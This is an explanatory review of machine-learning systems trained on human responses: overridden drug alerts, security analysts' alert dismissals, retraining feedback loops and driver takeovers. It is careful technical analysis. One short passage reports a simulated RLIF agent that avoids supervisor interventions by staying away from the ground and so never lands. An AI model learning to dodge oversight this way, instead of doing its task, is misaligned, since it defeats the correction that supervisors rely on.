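The doctors' high score came almost entirely from ignoring irrelevant alerts. They responded well to only 13 of the 28 appropriate alerts. If a developer labeled every overridden alert irrelevant, 340 of the 355 labels (about 96%) would be correct, but the other 15 would mark appropriate alerts as irrelevant.

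The researchers drew 200 alerts that the log showed as overridden and 182 that it showed as not overridden. Appropriate alerts made up 7.0% of the first group and 7.7% of the second, so the log was almost useless for identifying them. This was partly because doctors often dropped an order and then placed it again. The published totals imply that at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as not overridden were in fact overridden.

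The researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions, so the 7.3% figure does not describe hospital alerts in general. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on the alerts and only 0.28 on the doctors' responses. They resolved their differences by discussion, but even reviewed labels can be unreliable when experts judge a colleague's decision from the chart.

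*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that about 32% of the drug-interaction alert overrides it reviewed were wrong, compared with about 4% in Seoul. The study covered primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which used a set of alerts screened to limit unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Of the 496 overrides reviewed, all by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 68.2% were appropriate.

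The focus on heavy overriders may explain part of that gap, and the quality of the alerts probably explains some of it. When a hospital removes irrelevant warnings, it also removes the easy, correct overrides, so a larger share of the remaining overrides are mistakes. A developer who measures the error rate of overrides and then improves the alerts would have to measure it again.

Some of these mistakes reach patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that counted actual and potential adverse drug events after overrides. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For alerts about kidney function, the figures were 30.8 and zero.

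A doctor may override an alert because they know the patient tolerates the drug, because they close every such box by habit, or because they didn't have time to read a warning they would have heeded. The log records the same click in each case. Some evidence suggests that crowding leads to bad overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. They also cite a simulation in which clinicians under time constraints mishandled some alerts by acting automatically. If crowding makes doctors dismiss valid warnings, these errors bias the data toward dismissal. Developers could at least use the log's timestamps to find overrides made when several alerts arrived together, and send a sample for review.

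### Predicting the click

Poly and colleagues built an early system trained on doctors' responses. The software at their hospital in Taiwan had raised alerts on 9,213 prescriptions in ten months, about 3% of the total. When the same patient, diagnosis and drug appeared more than once, the team kept only the most recent prescription, which left 6,453. This prevented one decision from counting many times. But if doctors in Taiwan behaved like those in New York, the responses the team kept were often copies of earlier ones.

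The team represented each prescription as a row of numbers, with 822 columns for the diagnosis, 262 for the type of drug, 227 for the physician and 29 for the department, along with the patient's sex. The team also lists age as an input. The model did not receive laboratory results or the dose.

The best of the five models, a neural network, had an area under the curve of 0.94. The Vanderbilt model scored 0.919 on the same ranking measure. The network correctly identified 87% of the alerts that doctors had accepted and 83% of those they had rejected. The abstract gives its overall accuracy as 85% and the results table as 88.5%, but the other published figures imply the lower number.

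The team randomly split the prescriptions into training and test sets, so many physicians probably had prescriptions in both. The score is therefore a better measure of how the model performs on doctors in its training data than on new ones.

In the test data, doctors accepted about 18% of the alerts that the network predicted they would reject. The team's proposal to hide or soften alerts with that prediction would have affected these accepted alerts too.

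Even a perfect predictor of clicks could be unsafe. Suppose the doctor will heed an alert with probability $q$, that heeding it prevents harm worth $b$ on average, and that the interruption costs $c$ in the same units. The alert is worth showing when

$$qb > c$$

A model trained on responses estimates $q$ but not $b$, so it gives the same score to any two alerts that doctors are equally likely to heed. Suppose two alerts each have a 5% chance of being heeded, and each interruption does 1 unit of harm. If heeding the first prevents an upset stomach, a benefit of 2 units, the expected benefit of showing it is 0.1 units, and the hospital should hide it. If heeding the second prevents a fatal reaction, a benefit of 1,000 units, the expected benefit is 50 units, and the hospital should show it.

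Hiding alerts that doctors would override anyway is defensible. In Seoul, a perfect predictor of overrides would have hidden 15 valid warnings, but the patients would have been no worse off, since their doctors ignored those warnings. With fewer irrelevant alerts, the doctors might also have paid more attention to the rest.

But this defence assumes that the doctor's response is fixed. If overload causes some overrides, as the New York data suggest, the same doctor might heed the same warning once there are fewer others, but a model trained on the overloaded period would already have hidden that warning. If the model also uses the doctor's identity, a doctor who dismisses everything under pressure would receive the fewest warnings, perhaps while needing them most.

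As a partial safeguard, Poly and colleagues proposed that the software still record every alert and email each physician a weekly report explaining how important the alerts had been. The report could catch a problem with a drug that a patient takes for months, but it would often come too late for a drug given once that same evening. Physicians could also reconsider the warnings without a patient waiting, and their second opinions could serve as reviewed labels, though the proposal does not include that step. Busy physicians may not read a weekly list of warnings that the model predicts they will reject.

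The hospital's records also did not include physicians' experience or working hours, so the team could not test whether doctors rejected more alerts late in a shift, or train the model to treat those rejections differently.

### Later suppression systems

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, went further and hid alerts from working clinicians. Their system at NYU Langone Health in New York handled reminders to offer patients the shingles vaccine. Only 5% of these reminders led to an order. The model's inputs included each clinician's recent and long-term response rates. Every day the system retrained on the previous day's data, scored the next day's appointments, and hid the reminder for any that scored below a threshold meant to remove about half of the reminders. In a simulation on past data,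 clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the reminders in the lower-scoring half.

For six weeks, the team switched the system on and off in alternate weeks. Reminders averaged 6,124 a week with it off and 3,541 with it on. Vaccine orders averaged 331 a week with it off and 326 with it on. Chance could easily explain the difference in orders, but three weeks in each condition are too few to rule out a 10% loss.

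With daily retraining on recent response rates, a temporary overload could also have lasting effects. A clinician who is too busy to respond for a month gets lower scores, so the system hides more reminders and the clinician has fewer chances to raise the scores. The pilot limited this problem because clinicians saw every reminder in the weeks when the system was off. A permanent system would need a similar source of unfiltered responses. The pilot also provides little support for hiding overdose warnings, since missing a vaccine reminder usually just delays the vaccination.

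Graafsma and colleagues describe a 2022 model built on nearly 3.5 million medication alerts from a US university medical centre. Its developers set it to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users would accept, and it could still filter out 54% of all alerts. This setting does not protect serious warnings that users habitually override, because hiding them counts as a success.

Hospitals had adopted only two of the ten systems in the review, and both looked for prescribing errors instead of predicting responses to alerts. One covered children's outpatient prescriptions at a Korean hospital. Its developers trained it on 137,802 normal and 1,609 erroneous prescriptions. Alerts fell from 1,613 a month to 158, and in testing the system caught 81% of errors.

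The other system, MedAware, ran silently for several months at a hospital in Israel before doctors in one internal medicine department began to see its alerts. It raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older rule-based system. Reviewers found 85% of its alerts clinically relevant, compared with 16% for the older system. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the result as nearly 100 times fewer alerts that were five times more relevant.

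If those percentages apply to all the alerts, the older system produced about 59 relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions and MedAware about three. A hospital that switched off the older rules because of the relevance percentages could therefore lose most of its useful warnings. MedAware ran on top of those rules and caught different problems, with 60% of its alerts coming from monitoring after the drug was prescribed.

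At Vanderbilt, people decided what to do with the patterns the model found. According to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), the team analysed 1,727 of the model's suggestions. Of these, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and clinicians supported another 20 in interviews. These 96 suggestions would have removed 9.3% of the alerts, far less than the automatic filters offered, but clinicians had backed every change. The remaining suggestions may also have been right, but the suicide-alert rule that clinicians rejected shows why someone should read them before the software applies them.

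Masud and colleagues warn that systems trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. They suggest that the software instead hide an allergy alert, or replace it with a passive note, if the patient has received the drug before without harm. They estimate that between 52% and 70% of the alerts in their data might qualify. Many patients received those earlier doses only because a doctor overrode a warning, but the method relies on what happened to the patient afterwards, so it does not matter whether the doctor was hurried. The method can still fail if nobody recorded a mild reaction, and some drugs, such as vancomycin, can cause a reaction in people who tolerated them before.

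None of these projects compared a model trained on hurried responses with one trained on reviewed labels, so we don't know whether pressure on the doctors made any of the models worse. Graafsma and colleagues also found that none of the ten studies had tested its model on data from another hospital, so a model that has learned one hospital's habits could perform differently elsewhere.

### When doctors stop opening the tool

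Feedback also disappears when doctors stop using a system. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes Shaked, a system built on several large language models that analyses the records of emergency patients at the Rambam hospital in Haifa and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) summarises a four-week trial of Shaked published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units, only one of which had the tool.

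Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open Shaked by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%). If a physician had an even chance of opening it for a patient at the start of a shift, and the odds fell at the same rate throughout, the chance would be about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight. With a steady flow of patients, more than 70% of the physician's uses in an eight-hour shift would come in the first four hours. A developer who collected feedback on Shaked's suggestions would therefore get little feedback from doctors late in their shifts.

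Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the reported figure is based on hours worked rather than tiredness. Doctors may also have different tasks late in a shift, such as finishing with patients whose diagnosis is already settled. Use also fell from 68% to 30% during the study, perhaps partly because the novelty faded. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Feedback from users would therefore overrepresent some kinds of decision as well as some hours.

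The reported results show when physicians opened Shaked, but they don't measure whether physicians' judgments of its suggestions became less accurate. A doctor who opens it in the ninth hour may assess a suggestion as carefully as in the first.

A developer could mistake a doctor's inaction for rejection. The Vanderbilt table counted taking no action as "not accepted". Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled Shaked outputs as clinically appropriate, so if a developer coded the Shaked data the same way, doctors would appear to reject more and more good advice as their shifts went on.

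## Security alert queues: learning from analysts' dismissals

The security company Sophos monitors other organisations' computers for signs of attack. Its analysts choose which alerts to investigate, and the company labels all the others benign at once. Sophos has trained a system on those choices and uses it to close most alerts before an analyst sees them. Hospitals have rarely taken this step with alerts that clinicians are predicted to override.

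### Triage in a security operations centre

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and cloud accounts. Software raises an alert when it detects activity that resembles an attack, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place. Analysts then triage the alerts, which means quickly sorting those that need investigation from those they can dismiss. Junior analysts usually do the triage and more senior ones investigate, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

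Very few alerts come from real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements at one large centre where the share was about 0.01%. Investigating a false alert takes some of an analyst's time, while dismissing a real one can leave an intruder inside the network. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the US retailer Target, which suffered a major breach even though its security software had raised alerts.

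Alert fatigue is as familiar in security operations as in hospitals. Analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms skim by severity score or write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define a measure of the harm, which is an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy some hours later. But the main evidence they cite for such a decline is analysts' own impressions, which can't show how large it is.

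Sophos analysts also switch between the networks of many customers, and often don't know what is normal in each. When they think an alert shows a real threat, they add it to an investigation, a file that groups the evidence about one event. The customer receives the file with suggested remedies, and analysts usually label its alerts malicious or benign after the review. Sophos labels an alert benign without such a review if it never enters an investigation.

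Analysts label about 90% of alerts between 1 and 16 minutes after the software creates them. That interval appears to include time in the queue, so analysts may spend much less time on the decision itself.

### How AACT predicts a dismissal

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the system that Sophos trained on these decisions. The data covered six months and 1,202,868 alerts, of which analysts had investigated 13%. AACT first categorizes each alert by the rule that raised it or by its title, after removing the names of people and machines from the title. The data contained 4,002 categories.

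AACT then looks up what analysts recently did with similar alerts. Its main measure is an investigation rate:

$$\text{investigation rate} = \frac{\text{alerts investigated}}{\text{alerts investigated} + \text{alerts dismissed}}$$

AACT calculates the share of alerts in the same category that analysts investigated over the past day, week and 30 days, leaving out alerts still waiting for a decision. It does this once for the customer and once for all customers. It does the same for each user account, computer or other item named in the alert, and keeps the highest rate among them. Suppose a customer's analysts investigated 2 of the last 40 unfamiliar sign-ins, a rate of 5%, and a new unfamiliar sign-in triggers an alert. If they also investigated yesterday's only alert about the same account, the account's rate for the day is 100%, and the new alert probably deserves attention.

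A classifier uses these rates to estimate the probability that an analyst would add the alert to an investigation. It also uses a few other facts, such as how long ago the category last appeared and how often analysts labelled similar alerts malicious. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. On alerts later than those in its training data, it scored 0.933 on the ranking measure that the hospital teams used. The customer's own investigation rate for the category influenced the predictions most.

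AACT closes every alert whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The rest go to analysts in order of priority, with a score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it. A higher threshold saves more work but closes more alerts that analysts would have investigated.

The counts of analysts' decisions are at most five minutes old, so AACT can react to a new attack without retraining, but it can react to analysts' mistakes just as quickly. If a hurried team dismisses a run of valid alerts in the morning, the investigation rate drops and AACT may close similar alerts that afternoon. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that customers usually point out mislabelled alerts in time for Sophos to correct them before the next training run. By then, however, the wrong labels may already have affected live scores. Customers are also probably better at correcting needless investigations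 than dismissed attacks, because they receive the investigations but may never hear about the attacks.

### What the live result measured

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and cut the number shown to analysts by 61%. Its false-negative rate, the share of alerts needing investigation that it wrongly closed, was 1.36%. Ndichu and colleagues give 2% as a typical limit for working systems.

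Sophos measured the rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. Each category made up an equal share of the sample so that common categories did not crowd out rare ones. An overall rate therefore has to weight each category by its share of all closures. Suppose AACT closes 9,000 alerts of a common type and 1,000 of a rare type, and analysts check 100 of each. If they find one mistake in the common type and ten in the rare type, 5.5% of the sample is wrong but only about 1.9% of all closures. Turcotte and colleagues do not report the sample size or a margin of error.

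If the live queue had the same mix as the six-month dataset, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts despite its low error rate, though this was less than one per customer per week. Most of these mistakes had limited consequences because one attack usually sets off several alerts. In all but two cases, AACT passed on another alert from the same event. It missed those two events because analysts had mislabelled alerts, and Sophos corrected the records after someone reported the events.

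Those two events are rare direct evidence that operators' mistakes made a working system fail. Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether the analysts were tired or rushed, so the events are not evidence about pressure. The team's experts accepted the 1.36% rate partly because they expect analysts to mislabel more alerts as the queue grows. The team did not measure this effect, but it is plausible, and it would mean that AACT improves the labels on the alerts it leaves in the queue.

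The measured rate also depends on analysts labelling the sampled alerts correctly. Ndichu and colleagues define the false-negative rate by an alert's true label, rather than the label an analyst gives it, but Sophos can count a mistake only if the analyst checking the alert recognises it. Suppose AACT closes 100 alerts from real attacks and ten of them enter the sample. If analysts recognise nine, the measured rate is nearly correct, but if they habitually dismiss that kind of alert and recognise only one, it is a tenth of the true rate. AACT is most likely to close the kinds of alert that analysts usually dismiss, so its mistakes and theirs will tend to overlap.

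Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on a public dataset of simulated attacks, in which the true labels are known. It removed about 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of the malicious ones. But the simulated analysts always gave the right label, so the test could not show how wrong labels affect AACT. Repeating it with some attacks labelled benign would be an easy way to measure that.

### How a bad month can become permanent

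In a retraining loop, a model's output shapes the decisions or data used to train its next version. Suppose one category produces 1,000 alerts a month, 60 of which need investigation, and the model can't tell which. Each month the company retrains the model on the previous month's records. If the recorded investigation rate is below 5%, the model closes every alert in the category. The company records every closed alert as a dismissal.

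| Month | Alerts shown to analysts | Alerts investigated | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, normal | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 2, rushed | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 3, normal | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4, normal | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the second month the team is short of staff and overlooks a third of the alerts that need investigation. The recorded rate of such alerts falls to 4%, so the new model closes every alert in the category. By the third month the analysts have recovered, but they no longer see these alerts. The recorded rate is now zero, so the next model closes them too. The analysts miss 20 alerts that need investigation in the rushed month, and the models miss 60 in every month that follows. The models appear to make no mistakes because every alert they close is recorded as benign.

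Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, had already studied this problem in hospital models. They used about 31,000 intensive care records from Boston to train models that predict death within 48 hours. They worried that a false prediction of death might lead doctors to stop treatment, after which the patient dies and the record confirms the prediction. They simulated yearly updates over two decades and assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death became a recorded death. The models became worse at ranking patients by their true risk, although the altered records could make them seem stable or even improving. In an earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that these false predictions kept increasing with each update if doctors always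 followed the model.

Doctors do not follow every prediction, so the worst case overstates the danger in most hospitals. It is more accurate for automatically closed alerts, which nobody looks at.

Keeping old data slowed the damage. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when they retrained on everything collected since the start, but made the models noticeably worse when they used a sliding window, which drops older records. Keeping old data would also slow the damage in the security example. If the company trained on the first two months together, the rate would be exactly 5% and the category would stay open.

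Correcting some of the model's errors at random also helped. The team compared a model that started with a false-positive rate of 20%, and had half its errors randomly corrected before they reached the records, with one that started at 10% and had no corrections. About the same number of errors entered the data at the first update, but the model with random corrections deteriorated considerably less. Adam and colleagues attribute this to random corrections removing some of the model's most confident errors, whereas a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones.

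Finding the wrong labels afterwards was much harder. On a set of credit records, none of the methods the team tried for finding mislabelled training examples did better than chance at detecting errors that the model had caused. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was the crude step of throwing out, before each update, every new case in which the model had predicted death.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the effect for CHARTwatch, a system that warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient may be about to deteriorate. A patient saved by a warning looks like a false alarm in the data, which can corrupt retraining. The team followed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Each update lowered the ranking score by less than two percentage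 points, but the losses added up. When people still make the decisions, repeated retraining may therefore degrade a model too slowly for a single before-and-after test to detect.

### AACT's two safeguards

Sophos leaves the alerts that AACT closed itself out of the training data, much as Adam and colleagues discarded their model's predicted deaths. This exclusion removed 728,834 alerts, or 61% of the six-month dataset. In the example, it would keep the 1,000 false dismissals from month three out of the training data.

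That alone would not reopen the category, because analysts would still make no new decisions about it. AACT also sets an investigation rate to zero when it has no decisions to count, so it could not distinguish a category nobody has checked from one analysts always dismiss.

The sample of alerts that AACT would have closed fills this gap, because it supplies new training data as well as measuring mistakes. Suppose the company in the example sends analysts 50 of the 1,000 alerts each month. On average, three will need investigation, which puts the rate back at 6% and reopens the category. But because the sample is small, fewer than three of the 50 would need investigation in about 42% of months, and the category would stay closed for another month.

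The sample has to be random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examines software that advises doctors against a laboratory test when it predicts the result with high confidence. If doctors always follow the advice, nobody learns what those tests would have shown. Whether doctors accept the advice probably depends on facts about the patient that the records lack, so acceptance rates may not be enough to correct for the missing results. With random selection, developers know how likely each case was to be chosen and can weight the results accordingly.

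Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how far a model can drift when its own labels stay in the training data. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model. Suppose also that each new model departs from its training data by at most $\delta$ in some average, such as the share of alerts labelled malicious. However many rounds follow, under their assumptions

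$$\text{total drift} \leq \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is one percentage point and people label half of the new examples, the drift can't exceed two points. If people label only 5%, the limit is 20 points. Drift here is measured against people's labels, so if analysts mislabel a kind of attack, a model can have no drift and still miss it.

AACT's sample has the same limitation, because the analysts who check it make ordinary triage decisions that are not reviewed. If the team in the example is still rushed and overlooks a third of the alerts that need investigation, the rate estimated from the sample will again be about 4% and the category will usually stay closed. Seeing AACT's score could also lead analysts to agree with it, unless Sophos hides the score on sampled alerts. Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether it does.

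For the future, they suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions that several analysts made independently. Both ideas would reduce random errors, but neither would help much if analysts share a habit of dismissing one kind of alert.

### REFINE and the meaning of perfect recall

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) presents a newer system and tests it on alerts from a large company's security operations centre. Chen and Long work at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In REFINE, a large language model reads each alert, looks up more information if necessary, and recommends that analysts dismiss or escalate it. The model follows written instructions, and REFINE learns by rewriting them.

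The model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and drafts the instructions. It then revises the instructions using small batches of alerts, giving priority to those that analysts escalated but the instructions would have dismissed. Finally, REFINE considers only versions with perfect recall, meaning that they escalate every alert analysts escalated among the 100, and picks the one that agrees with analysts most often. If no version qualifies, people keep handling the alerts.

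The team tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four types. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Alert type | Escalated by analysts, past 100 | Escalated by analysts, later 150 | Recall on later alerts | Accuracy on later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50 | 66 | 1.000 | 0.630 |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 40 | 60 | 0.807 | 0.777 |
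| Theft of login credentials | 8 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.537 |
| Remote control by an attacker | 9 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

For suspicious programs, REFINE missed about 12 of the 60 escalated alerts in an average run. Two rival methods of improving instructions did worse, with recalls of 0.49 and 0.58. But the same language model had a recall of 0.773 with no learned instructions, so training helped REFINE catch only about two more alerts. The perfect scores also come from small samples. A system that misses 45% of remote-control attacks in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five in a test.

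The low accuracy on credential theft was a safer kind of failure because REFINE missed none of the alerts that analysts had escalated. New security tools and employee applications had begun to set off harmless alerts, and REFINE escalated many of them because it had no earlier examples of those programs. This created extra work.

Unlike Turcotte and colleagues, who regard mislabelling as a weakness, the REFINE team treats disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards. They say their labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk, "rather than a universal ground truth". Two analysts can treat similar alerts differently and both be right. For example, an alert about a dangerous internet address may need escalation one week but not the next, if the company has blocked the address in between.

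Haste can also lead analysts to treat similar alerts differently. REFINE prompts the language model to find what distinguishes such alerts and turn that difference into a rule. If the analysts differed only because one was rushing, nothing in the alerts explains it. With only 100 examples, the model could easily mistake a coincidence for the reason and write a rule that causes it to dismiss real attacks.

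The recall requirement does not protect against this. Suppose 50 of the 100 past alerts came from real attacks, but hurried analysts escalated 40 of them and dismissed the other 10. One set of instructions escalates exactly those 40, while another escalates all 50.

| | Escalates the analysts' 40 | Escalates all 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by analysts' labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy by analysts' labels | 100% | 90% |
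| Share of real attacks caught | 80% | 100% |

Both sets pass the recall test, but REFINE would choose the worse one because that set agrees with the analysts more often. Perfect recall on these labels means only that the system catches every past attack the analysts caught. The labels treat the analysts' wrong dismissals as correct, so the accuracy goal rewards the system for copying them.

The team proposes checking a sample of closed alerts after deployment, as at Sophos. A single missed threat in the sample or a clear drop in accuracy would start a new round of learning. Each round would replace the old alerts with a fresh set of recent ones, so that outdated standards do not persist. This has the same drawback that Adam and colleagues found with sliding windows. If the latest period was rushed, its decisions could make up the whole training set.

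Neither team reports how analysts' decisions varied with workload or hours on shift. Sophos may have the data to test the effect of workload. Its daily alert counts sometimes jump because of a misconfigured rule or a failure to remove duplicates, which adds work without a change in the attacks. The company could compare how analysts handled unrelated categories of alerts on those days and on ordinary days. If they investigated a smaller share of similar alerts when the queue was long, a difference in standards would be an unlikely explanation.

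## Driver takeovers used to retrain driving software

A driver's takeover leaves a fuller record than an analyst's dismissal of a security alert, where the log rarely includes what an investigation would have found. The car keeps recording after the driver takes control, so developers can see what the software was planning and what the driver did instead.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained driving software on takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each time a driver or safety tester took control, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. Each segment contains the camera and laser-scanner readings, the software's planned paths, and the car's movements under human control. Most takeovers concerned navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) or avoiding obstacles (22.3%). After removing faulty recordings, the team had 11,162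 segments.

Takeover records can mislead a developer in two ways. The driver may have acted too late, so the log shows a last-moment rescue instead of good driving. Or the car's plan may have been sound, and the driver took over out of nervousness, habit or a wish to go somewhere else.

### How late and how necessary takeovers are

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assistance software that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. In 60% of the takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping at a traffic light or sign. Many of these are poor evidence that the software drove badly, because the driver wanted a manoeuvre that the software was not designed to perform. Classifying takeovers is also difficult. When members of the research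 team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals for only 79.4% of the clips.

Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver only kept to the lane or followed another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the software switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The logged time of a takeover is therefore close to the driver's first movement. The delay that matters for training is between the software's mistake and that first movement, but the log does not record when the mistake began.

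The danger often kept growing after the takeover. A common measure of this danger is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the software switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the software switched off.

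Time to collision can keep falling even after a prompt takeover, so the fall does not prove that the drivers were late. If the gap is $s$ and the closing speed is $c$, the time to collision falls until the car is decelerating, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than $c^2/s$. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that is 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking that even a prompt driver needs a moment to reach. But if a model learns only from what drivers do after a takeover, its first examples from these takeovers still come from situations that are already becoming more dangerous.

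The delay also varies too much to correct by a fixed amount. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request from the car. Drivers who take over unprompted may behave differently, but there is no reason to expect them all to be late by the same amount.

### Learning from the correction or from the interruption

The first methods for learning from takeovers trained the model on the driver's corrections. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed *HG-DAgger* to improve on an older method that switched control between person and model at random. They suspected that this switching made the controls feel sluggish and worsened the person's steering. In HG-DAgger, the driver decides when to take over and keeps control until the car is safe. The model learns to copy the driver's actions during those stretches.

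Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger, which retrains driving software on driver takeovers, in a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. With HG-DAgger, the car had no collisions and never left the road. With the older DAgger method, it had one collision and left the road once, and with plain imitation of human driving, it had one collision and left the road six times. The test was too small to prove much. They also warned that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it, which rules out many operators under pressure.

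Late takeovers make HG-DAgger worse because they show the model how to escape trouble but not how to avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measured this by training a simulated humanoid robot on equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late they came. The robot scored 4,165 points after training on prompt corrections, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. This is direct evidence that late feedback produces a worse system, although the corrections came from software rather than a person.

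*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on the fact that a person intervened, regardless of the quality of the correction. The method gives the model a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step, then uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model to collect as much reward as possible over time. Luo and colleagues reasoned that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor demonstration, but the car should still learn to avoid that situation.

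In a simulated walking task, an artificial expert supplied the corrections, although it reached only about 20% of the reference score itself. A model trained with RLIF reached 103%, and one trained with HG-DAgger reached 12%. When the expert intervened at random moments, RLIF reached only 19%. RLIF can therefore tolerate poor corrections, but it needs people to intervene at informative moments.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that a model can fail to learn a task when interventions contain too little information. In the paper's simulation, a supervisor stopped a spacecraft only when it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so the craft never landed. The paper's new method also penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, and with that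 penalty the craft learned to land. When the supervisor reacted late, RLIF got worse, but the new method still performed well.

If nervous drivers take over during many safe lane changes, a model trained only to avoid takeovers may stop changing lanes. Takeovers would then become rarer even though the car was driving worse.

Another way to deal with delay is to ask people how late they were. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, people supervised a simulated car and later graded each intervention from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The training method used these grades to identify the earlier situations the car should avoid. On a simulated highway, the resulting model crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of this gain came from extra runs without a supervisor, and the failure rate was 50% when those runs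 were left out. When the researchers replaced people's grades with the delay the researchers had requested in advance, the rate was 58%. People's later judgments of their own lateness were therefore useful, but grading every takeover would burden ordinary drivers.

### Moving a correction earlier

Much research on takeovers in driving has avoided the problem of imperfect drivers by simulating perfect ones. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, noted a lack of open takeover data. They used a rule-based expert with access to the exact position of everything in the simulation, and trained their model to prefer the expert's action to its own. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used the same kind of expert but also trained on the second before each takeover, which they labelled with an instruction such as stopping to avoid a collision. Their model's average time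 to collision was about 12% longer than that of a strong existing model.

Ren and colleagues used real drivers, whose actions they could not assume to be right. Ten times a second, their software plans 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest. Direct imitation trains a model to copy the path the car actually followed over the next six seconds. Starting two seconds before a takeover, that path contains two seconds of the software's driving and four seconds of the driver's, so the model learns to repeat the software's mistake for two seconds and then recover.

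To produce a better target, the team moves the driver's correction earlier. Let $p(u)$ be the car's recorded position $u$ seconds from now, in metres from where it is now. For a shift of $\Delta$ seconds, point $k$ of the new path is

$$p(0.1k + \Delta) - p(\Delta), \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, 60$$

The first term is a position from later in the recording. The second moves the path back to start at the car's current position. The team uses shifts of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. The log continues for 30 seconds after the takeover, so it includes recorded positions for the end of each shifted path.

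Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a van parked 40 metres ahead. The driver takes over after two seconds and steers left.

| Seconds from now | Recorded path | Correction moved 2 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m ahead, 0 m left | 10 m ahead, 0.5 m left |
| 2 | 20 m ahead, 0 m left | 20 m ahead, 2 m left |
| 3 | 30 m ahead, 0.5 m left | 30 m ahead, 3 m left |
| 4 | 40 m ahead, 2 m left | 40 m ahead, 3 m left |

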